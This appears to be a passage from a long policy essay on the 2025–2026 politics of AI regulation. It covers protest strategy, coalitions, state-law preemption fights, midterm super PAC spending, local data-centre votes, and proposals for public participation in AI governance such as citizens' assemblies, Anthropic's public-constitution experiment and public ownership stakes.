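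Whether pressure works also depends on how much discretion officials have. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* describes a study by Grandy and Hiatt of licences for American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. A radical flank helped activists achieve some of their aims when agencies had wide discretion, but not when the law gave agencies little. If the same pattern holds for AI, militant protest would be more useful against a data centre, which a council can refuse, than against a frontier model, which New York's regulators have no power to block.

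Leicht also argued in March 2026 that the campaign for a pause had no moderate allies to help. Democratic senators such as John Fetterman had rejected the moratorium on data centres within hours instead of proposing a milder version. But by September the heads of several leading AI companies were backing a slower pace, so a moderate position did emerge, whether or not the campaign contributed to it.

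### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Explanations of the April 2026 petrol bomb attack conflict. Transformer argues that frightened people lacked a political outlet, and a computer simulation offers some support. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) found that a moderate movement prevailed when the authorities responded to protest and protesters could dispute that they had failed. Repeated, undeniable failure could leave people disengaged but prepared to use radical methods. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and the man police arrested had been in contact with organised campaigners, having reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum.

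The message that AI will kill everyone could instead be to blame, since someone who is certain of it may decide that violence is the lesser evil even if they have a political outlet. The journalist Brian Merchant thinks people sympathise with attacks on executives less because of AI safety than because democracy barely constrains billionaires. Many who applauded the attack online seemed to come from outside the safety-focused camp. But their reactions reveal little about the attacker's motives, and a single case can't show whether organising would have prevented the attack.

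### The risk of becoming one party's cause

American climate politics shows what can happen when one party adopts a cause. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, proposed to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 Republicans repealed or shortened many of its tax credits. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid this kind of polarisation "at all costs".

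A partisan AI law would be harder to pass. Democrats avoided the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement by using a procedure for taxes and spending, which would not cover most rules on how companies train and test models.

Polls already show Democrats and Republicans moving apart on the pace of AI. An analyst in GZERO Media wonders whether a politician will come to dominate either party by emphasising AI, as Trump did with trade. Such a politician could finally make AI matter to voters, but might also lead the other party to oppose regulation.

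An alliance between the two populist wings might not solve the problem, because a federal law also needs votes from some moderates. Leicht notes that moderates in both parties distrust anything that comes from both extremes, so ideas shared by Sanders and the Republican Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law.

Some evidence suggests that AI will divide people less than climate change has. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but reduced their political engagement and their support for the most extreme petitions. These results make polarisation seem less of a worry, but they also suggest that a majority would be hard to mobilise.

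### Separate organisations or one coalition

Leicht would prefer organisations that each speak for a narrow group on a question its members already care about, such as workers on employment or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. Groups like this have no common programme for outsiders to capture, and a scandal in one does less damage to the others. They can still support each other in particular campaigns.

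Hardly anyone belongs to a narrow group with a direct interest in how companies train frontier models. Illustrators could win payment for their work, and parents could win age limits, without any change in how dangerous models are tested. A government could also settle with each group separately. Encode's co-sponsorship of SB 53 suggests a partial answer to this problem, but it went well beyond the narrow issue for which Leicht praises the group.

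A single coalition can keep its member organisations from settling separately if they agree beforehand on demands that none of them will drop. They would have to include rules for frontier AI in that agreement, because their own members would seldom demand them. No existing coalition has published such an agreement. Organisations that remain separate could also sign one for a particular bill, which would preserve much of the independence that Leicht values.

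Four months before his essay against a movement, Leicht argued in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that coalition-building through parties and unions was "essential" for proposals to spread control of AI more widely. Ordinary people stood to gain directly from those proposals, which promised them continued economic relevance. He seems to object mainly to coalitions whose central aim most members do not share. If so, a coalition that fought for public control of AI would be safer from capture than one that used people's anger about jobs to build support for preventing extinction.

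### What had come true by late 2026

Several of Leicht's forecasts from September 2025 can now be compared with events:

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The effort to build a movement would gain support | Largely right: well over 200 organisations endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, though protests about extinction stayed small |
| Other causes would displace frontier safety | Mixed: data centres attracted far more local organising, but the declaration kept its demand to prohibit superintelligence |
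| Politicians would dismiss public support as astroturf | Little sign of it: industry figures made the charge, but seven major presidential candidates contacted Alex Bores about AI |
| Extreme members would discredit moderate proposals | No sign of it in polls: 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards five months after the attack on Altman's house |
| A populist presidential campaign would take over the issue | Too early to judge before 2028 |

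The evidence on discredit is the easiest to overrate. Support for safety standards might have been even higher without the attack, and a poll of voters is weak evidence of whether officials trust safety experts less than they did. Displacement has not been fully tested either. The full test will come when Congress offers a coalition's other members what they want on jobs or children in return for dropping rules on frontier models.

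## What coalitions have won so far

That test is still to come, but opponents have fought the AI industry since 2025 over state laws, seats in Congress and land for data centres. They have won more often than step 4 of the critics' argument suggests they would, though not always because of an alliance across camps and parties.

### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. A clause in it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Budget rules exclude clauses that have little to do with money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband funds.

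Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the clause, and so did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups, musicians and two of the three AI camps also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, accepted a five-year version that exempted such laws, then withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

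The number of votes the opponents needed is more informative than the number they got. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the clause, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn and the Republican governors could win over those four, which progressive groups were unlikely to do. This is the best evidence for step 5, because an alliance confined to one party would probably have lost. But the governors and attorneys general were also protecting their own powers, as state officials do when Washington tries to override their laws on other subjects. They may have acted without a coalition prompting them, and they have easier access to senators than most campaigners.

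House Republican leaders tried again in November, looking for a way to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down. Trump publicly urged them on. The leaders gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. But the states still faced the threat of lawsuits and lost funding, and the coalition that had twice prevailed in Congress had no chance to vote the order down.

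### New York's law and its author's defeat

New York defied the order about a week later, when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version in March. Gioino reports that the 55 organisations behind the act ranged from AI policy groups to groups concerned about chatbots in schools. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, said the opposition was always the same "small subset of Silicon Valley".

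The coalition got most of the safety duties it wanted, and its breadth may explain why New York passed a law. But Democrats controlled the state government, and California had already passed SB 53, which the amended act closely follows. Large developers had to meet similar duties in California anyway, so the final version added little to their obligations.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Bores was the obvious target when he ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. He finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member.

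By the reported figures, Public First, the network that wanted more regulation, spent far more on the Bores race than Leading the Future, which wanted less, so the common account of industry money crushing a reformer doesn't fit well. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a little more than Gioino reported, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, based on federal election records. The rest of the $40 million or more in outside money came from other groups.

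Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. He had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, which gave him an advantage unrelated to AI. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected the RAISE Act.

Such spending is partly meant to frighten other legislators, and even a doubtful victory could do that. Scott Wiener is the clearest counterexample. He wrote California's SB 53 and won a San Francisco seat in Congress in November with Public First's support. Sledge suggests that the Bores race may even have hurt the industry by drawing attention to its money. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

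### Spending and results in November

Estimates of AI spending on the midterms differ because people count different things. Gage counts $72.3 million in independent expenditures that super PACs had reported by 6 November. Stan's article on the results cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, but that includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry. Super PACs had further reports due on 3 December, so the final totals may be higher.

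Here too, the side that wanted more regulation outspent the other:

| Group | Reported spending | Main general-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right, chiefly Leading the Future | $27.9 million | Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered; it won mostly in safe seats |
| Safety-focused camp, chiefly Public First | $44.4 million together with the AI populists | Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; four of its Republicans lost and one, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won |
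| AI populists: Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Included above | Every candidate they opposed lost |

These figures leave out a lot. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left, so it evidently spent heavily on things that independent expenditures don't cover. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave to the non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be used on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network. A restricted gift can still help an election campaign indirectly by funding other work that donors would otherwise have to fund.

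Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the federal records Gage used. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

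Success rates can mislead in either direction. White explains how Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spreading small sums among likely winners rewards friendly politicians and makes a group look powerful. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats mean equally little, although the members of Congress it helped may still feel grateful.

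### Why the Democratic wave hides the effect of money

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress, which makes it hard to tell whether advertising about AI changed any results. Suppose a Republican won a district by four points in 2024, faced heavy advertising about AI in 2026, and lost by three. If similar districts without the advertising also swung by seven points, the advertising had no effect. Groups make its effect even harder to measure by choosing vulnerable opponents, who are likely to lose in a bad year whatever anyone spends.

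Gage counts 11 defeats among the populists' 11 targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat, which makes it the most interesting of the ten, though many local matters can decide a single House race.

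Husted's defeat is hard to credit to any one group. Tomorrow Together announced $2.5 million of advertisements against him and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Brown made data centres a central theme of his campaign, and voters who opposed having one in their community backed him, according to exit polls by CBS News (2026). But he also led by a wide margin among voters who thought the economy was in bad shape, and many people probably belonged to both groups.

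Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. If AI had decided many races, Republicans who favoured AI safeguards should have done better than Republicans whom the industry supported, but Stan's article on the results reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. This is only a rough test, because the numbers are small and the two networks chose different districts.

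Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls for similar caution. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of publication were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans in Congress already leaned towards the booster end on data centres, averaging 3.64 on a scale from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. A wave against Republicans would therefore have removed many boosters even if no voter had thought about AI. A proper comparison would test whether Republican sceptics survived more often than boosters in equally marginal seats.

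The elections are evidence against the simplest form of step 4, in which organised money reliably beats everyone else. Despite the accelerationists' money, Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive races it entered, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the safety-focused and populist groups had organised money too, so the election was hardly a victory for an unorganised public. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles, and a year without a wave election would be a fairer test of the effect of its spending.

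### How much data centres weighed with voters

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% had called data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

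Most of the difference comes from the questions, because only the October question made people choose a single issue. Data centres may also have mattered because of their effect on prices. Reason points out that people's main objection to them is the cost of electricity, and the cost of living was the most common top concern in the October poll.

Reason, which defends data centres, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, a finding that doesn't fit its own headline. The magazine suggests that most candidates had already turned against data centres, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the issue more in difficult districts, where they would have done worse anyway. Campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post before the election that the message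 was performing poorly.

CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates. A ballot measure lets these voters act on that opinion without abandoning their party.

### Local votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Other counts differ slightly, but the overall result is the same. The day after the election, Reason reported two industry wins, and Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes Fortune's figure of 45 measures, with one industry win.

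Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists some of the Ohio results. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

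The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people where a large data centre already had approval. Residents voted 325 to 105 against new rules for future large projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the rules would have required an independent review of each project's technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings supported by substantial evidence. They would not have affected the existing project. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, disputes that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. He may be right, since the rules would also have covered other large developments.

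The Harwood proposal called for outside review, published information and a hearing before approval, much as many critics want for frontier models. Its defeat is weak evidence about such procedures in general, because only 430 people voted and the town had its own history with the developer. But it suggests that an outright refusal may be easier to campaign for than a better process.

Opponents of data centres had some advantages in these contests. Places where nobody objected had little reason to hold a vote, so the 41 communities were not a random sample. People also often resist large industrial buildings near their homes, whatever the buildings are used for. But opposition extended beyond the places that voted. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

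The campaigns were mostly local and had no common list of demands. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces part of the opposition to Black environmental organisers who had fought for years over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) found that voters were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control. Voters can have all of these concerns without an opinion about how a company tests its models. The votes show that people in different parties can defeat the industry when they have a specific decision to make, but the votes don't support step 6, because frontier AI was never among the demands.

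Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These results may lead to wider rules on where data centres can be built.

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills go much further than anything coalitions have yet passed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would:

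- outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits;
- pause the development of advanced AI;
- create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill has not become law. Libertarian critics object that the list of precursor traits would make some of today's systems illegal. In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

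Conservatives such as Steve Bannon had endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but both of the bill's lead sponsors are from the left. Earlier, in September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them. Hawley also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in a bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Neither bill had become law by the midterms.

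The White House is a further obstacle, as Trump's threats in September over a slowdown showed. The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and write bills from January 2027, but Trump can still veto those bills.

### Which decisions the wins have changed

The defeat of the ban on state laws preserved the states' power to regulate AI without itself regulating anything. The other wins each affected a particular kind of decision:

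| Decision | What opponents of the industry have won | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Bans, restrictions or advisory votes in 40 local contests | A developer can build elsewhere |
| Disclosure | Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Companies write their own safety frameworks |
| Liability | A 2025 California law that lets people sue over harm from companion chatbots | It covers one kind of product |
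| Training, pace and release | No binding power to refuse, delay or stop a frontier model | The proposals that would create one have failed or are pending |

Local refusals of data centres could indirectly slow AI development, since training a frontier model requires enormous computing power. If enough places refused, developers would have to wait longer or pay more. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 40 local votes are unlikely to have that effect.

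Illinois's requirement for independent evaluation comes closest to belonging in the last group. A bad evaluation could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the requirement does not let the state block the release. No coalition had a part in the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the September accord is voluntary.

In 2025, the 55 organisations got a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models through New York's legislature, but it was dropped during negotiations with the governor.

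## Asking the public directly: consultations, assemblies and ownership

No coalition has yet won the power to refuse a frontier model. Some political theorists and campaigners favour a more direct route, in which companies or governments ask a cross-section of people what they want, or give the public a stake in the companies. If this worked, step 5 of the critics' argument would be wrong, because nobody would have to unite the camps first.

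### Being asked, being heard and being able to decide

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen Americans about its next model, and they tell it to wait six months. If the developer publishes their answer but releases the model on schedule, it has only asked them. If it waits two months because of what they said, their answer has influenced its decision. Their answer is binding only if someone could stop the developer from releasing the model before the six months are up.

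The planner Sherry Arnstein drew similar distinctions in 1969 with a "ladder" of citizen participation. It runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and Arnstein placed consultation among the forms of tokenism in the middle. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI and argues that people should own the data collectively and oversee how developers design AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* uses the term "participation-washing" for ethics boards and public forums that leave a company in full control.

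Being heard still has some value. According to *Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, people want "the chance to speak up and the courtesy of being heard" on AI as on other public matters. But a company that gives people this chance can also take it away. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* therefore argues that companies can align AI with the public interest only if the public can contest their decisions.

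### Landemore's three tiers

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a plan in August 2026 for consulting people all over the world. She would prefer several years of face-to-face deliberation, but doubts that there is time. Her plan therefore starts with the fastest method and uses slower ones to correct it:

1. **Consultation through AI models.** Companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI. They could also report results by region, so that an average did not hide real disagreements.
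2. **Online deliberation.** People would discuss the questions with one another in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They could correct the first draft or replace parts of it.
3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and towns would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

Landemore starts with the companies because nobody else can reach so many people at once. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that this would limit the draft's legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women campaigned for decades to win the vote, and companies could make irreversible decisions about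 AI in much less time.

Landemore also concedes that the models are biased. *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. A model with such values might distort the answers it summarised. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control all the models. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes stricter standards, under which readers could trace a summary back to what people said and people could challenge how it represents them.

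The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects that those who refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and chips. Someone would have to impose those penalties, but the governments and companies that control the chips are among those the constitution is meant to restrain.

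### An assembly to set the pace

In September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) gave a reason why companies might want a global assembly. Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and chases the hare only out of fear that the others will leave.

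Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five AI companies, racing is worth 7 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that all four rivals will too. If it is 90% sure that each rival will slow down, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so it races. At 95% each, the chance rises to 81% and it slows down. A little more trust can change the outcome without coercion.

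Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness every side believes. Outside evaluators could inspect the models, but a rival has little reason to believe evaluators who are engaged by the developer and apply its own risk thresholds. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible, though it would still depend on the evaluators for its facts.

Their argument fails if a lead in AI is worth more than a shared slowdown. A company or country that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would race even if it were certain that everyone else would wait. Somebody would then have to enforce the slowdown, because trust would not be enough.

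### What citizens' assemblies can decide

A citizens' assembly is like a large jury. Organisers choose members by lottery to reflect the population, experts brief them, and they deliberate before making recommendations. Irish assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then changed the constitution in referendums in 2015 and 2018. The assemblies helped break a deadlock, but their recommendations became binding only through the referendums.

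The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows what can happen without that second step. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its recommendations "without filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an agenda from One Project, a group that campaigns for economic democracy, wrongly describes the recommendations as binding.

Assemblies also suit some decisions about AI better than others. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that an assembly is well placed to decide how much risk society should accept, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident requires specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy, so an assembly is badly placed to do it. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

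Under this division of labour, an assembly could decide that no company may release a model with more than a certain chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, and experts would estimate that chance for each model. The public would make a real decision, but whoever made the estimates would still have a great deal of power when experts disagreed.

Several American assemblies on AI are under way, including one in Snohomish County, Washington. Baobao Zhang, who led an earlier one, recommends in *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that federal science and humanities agencies fund such assemblies to keep them independent of companies.

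### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

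The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and anything irrelevant, offensive or unclear.

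The researchers did not simply choose the most popular statements. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers calculated a score for each statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". Because the score multiplies the groups' levels of support, a large group cannot outvote a smaller one. For example, suppose group A has 65% of the participants and group B has the rest. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B support a statement, 76% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The effective threshold was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass.

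According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the public's list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. About half the ideas overlapped. The public list emphasized objectivity and making answers accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

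Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to both found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

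Anthropic decided which part of the 1,002 participants' work to keep. It later said that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a completely new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which credits people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. Landemore objects that the outsiders were a handful of experts and did not include the general public.

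Anthropic has since consulted many more people, using an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes this as the largest qualitative study of its kind. Participants described how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared. Their answers may improve a product, but they did not vote on any decision, and people who avoid Claude were not interviewed.

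### Experiments at OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. One Project notes that its experiments never became binding.

Meta held larger discussions, which it called Community Forums. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep their data. The forums show that deliberation can work across many countries,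 but they are weaker evidence that it changes what a company does.

Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into an effort by several companies. Rose also says many early public-input projects in the field were "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from real decisions. Members of the Stanford team agree in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". They took news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that small groups often set such rules in private. Meta had been holding forums for about three years when they wrote.

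Rose argues that consultation also builds trust and cites Audrey Tang's figures from Taiwan, where public trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so digital consultation can explain only part of the rise.

### Austin's tests

Austin argues that any legitimate system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Anthropic used almost the same words for its own method, which Anthropic (2023) said increased "representation, accountability, and transparency". In their ordinary sense, the three tests give the public constitution a mixed result:

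| Test | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography | It did not match them by race, and it left out foreigners and anyone unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Transparent | The researchers published the anonymised votes, their code and both constitutions | Nobody could check directly whether the trained model followed the public's principles |
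| Accountable | The researchers explained their choices and the method's limits | Anthropic remained free to ignore the result |

Better sampling and measurement could fix most of the problems with representation and transparency, but accountability would require Anthropic to give up some power. The exercise was also narrow. Participants chose rules for how a chatbot should answer, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model. The moderators removed the statement that AI "should report illegal activity", because a constitution alone could not make the model do so.

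### Ownership and dividends

If consultation leaves the decision with a company's owners, the public could become an owner too. Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, reports growing support among American workers for requiring AI companies to put half their stock into a public wealth fund. One Project wants the public to hold a "governing share" in every AI company above a certain size, through institutions that the government of the day does not control. It expects this to be easiest in a crisis, when a company needs a bailout and the state can demand shares in return.

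Owning shares brings control only if the shares carry enough votes. Because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, a public fund with half of the company's other shares would have about 25% of the vote and lose whenever the founders opposed it. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, could give the public far more influence at almost no cost to the company's profits. A golden share with a veto over new training runs would let the public stop a developer from starting one, a decision that no American law covers.

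Someone would still have to cast the public's vote. Politicians could use it to reward allies, and professional fund managers might seek only the highest return. One Project would use citizens' assemblies, which again raises the question of who would make the institution obey them. One Project also cites Germany, where workers fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. But shareholders can choose the chair, who can break ties.

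One Project proposes a public dividend that would collect part of the wealth AI creates in every industry it transforms and let people decide together how to spend it. Thousands of cities already use participatory budgets like this, and Porto Alegre in Brazil allocated up to $160 million this way in a single year. The dividend would not give people control of the technology itself.

A dividend might even make it harder to restrain AI development. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays every resident a yearly sum, and One Project admires how fiercely Alaskans defend it. People who received a similar cheque from AI would have a reason to oppose any slowdown that reduced it. A legislature could weaken this incentive by paying the dividend from a broadly invested fund, as Alaska does, so that the cheques depended less on any one company's growth.

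### Can "democratic AI" silence minorities?

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley warns that some appeals to democracy would impose one set of values on everyone. He calls this "homogenizing democracy" and contrasts it with a pluralist kind, which lets people with very different beliefs control their government without controlling one another's lives. In a town where 80% of residents are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, the Muslims may never get a mosque if residents vote on everything anyone builds.

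Masley sees the same danger when opponents of data centres claim that nobody wants AI, although about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day. He also doubts that chatbots should reflect majority opinion. More Americans have a favourable view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than an unfavourable one, and Masley is glad that the main AI models do not reflect that favourable view. He expects models would become much more conservative, and often more wrong or hateful, if people voted on their values. He would rather let different communities have powerful models of their own.

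*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar concern about Anthropic's experiment, calling it "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, because the consensus score limited the larger group's power. But the experiment had only two groups, so the score could not protect a minority too small to form its own. In Masley's town, the Muslims might be outnumbered in a group of people who agreed with them about taxes.

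The experiment is also some evidence against Masley's forecast. Besides being less biased, the public's model showed no measurable shift towards conservative or liberal opinions. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. However, participants voted on general principles such as objectivity, and they might have produced a worse model if they had voted directly on evolution or Jefferson Davis.

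A pluralist can accept much of Masley's argument about chatbots and still want public control of frontier development. A Catholic and a Muslim can use different chatbots, but they share the risk from a model that helps someone release a virus. The decision to train or release such a model affects everyone, so leaving it to the company also imposes one view on the rest. Masley largely agrees, and thinks people have a right to demand action against dangerous new weapons and concentrated power, just as they have a right to a say in whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons.

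Pluralists would therefore limit what a majority may decide. An assembly could set safety requirements for all frontier models without dictating the religious or political views they express, and courts could protect people's rights against the assembly. The boundary would not always be clear. A rule against models that help with surveillance, for instance, concerns both public safety and contested values.

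### Who could make a company accept the result?

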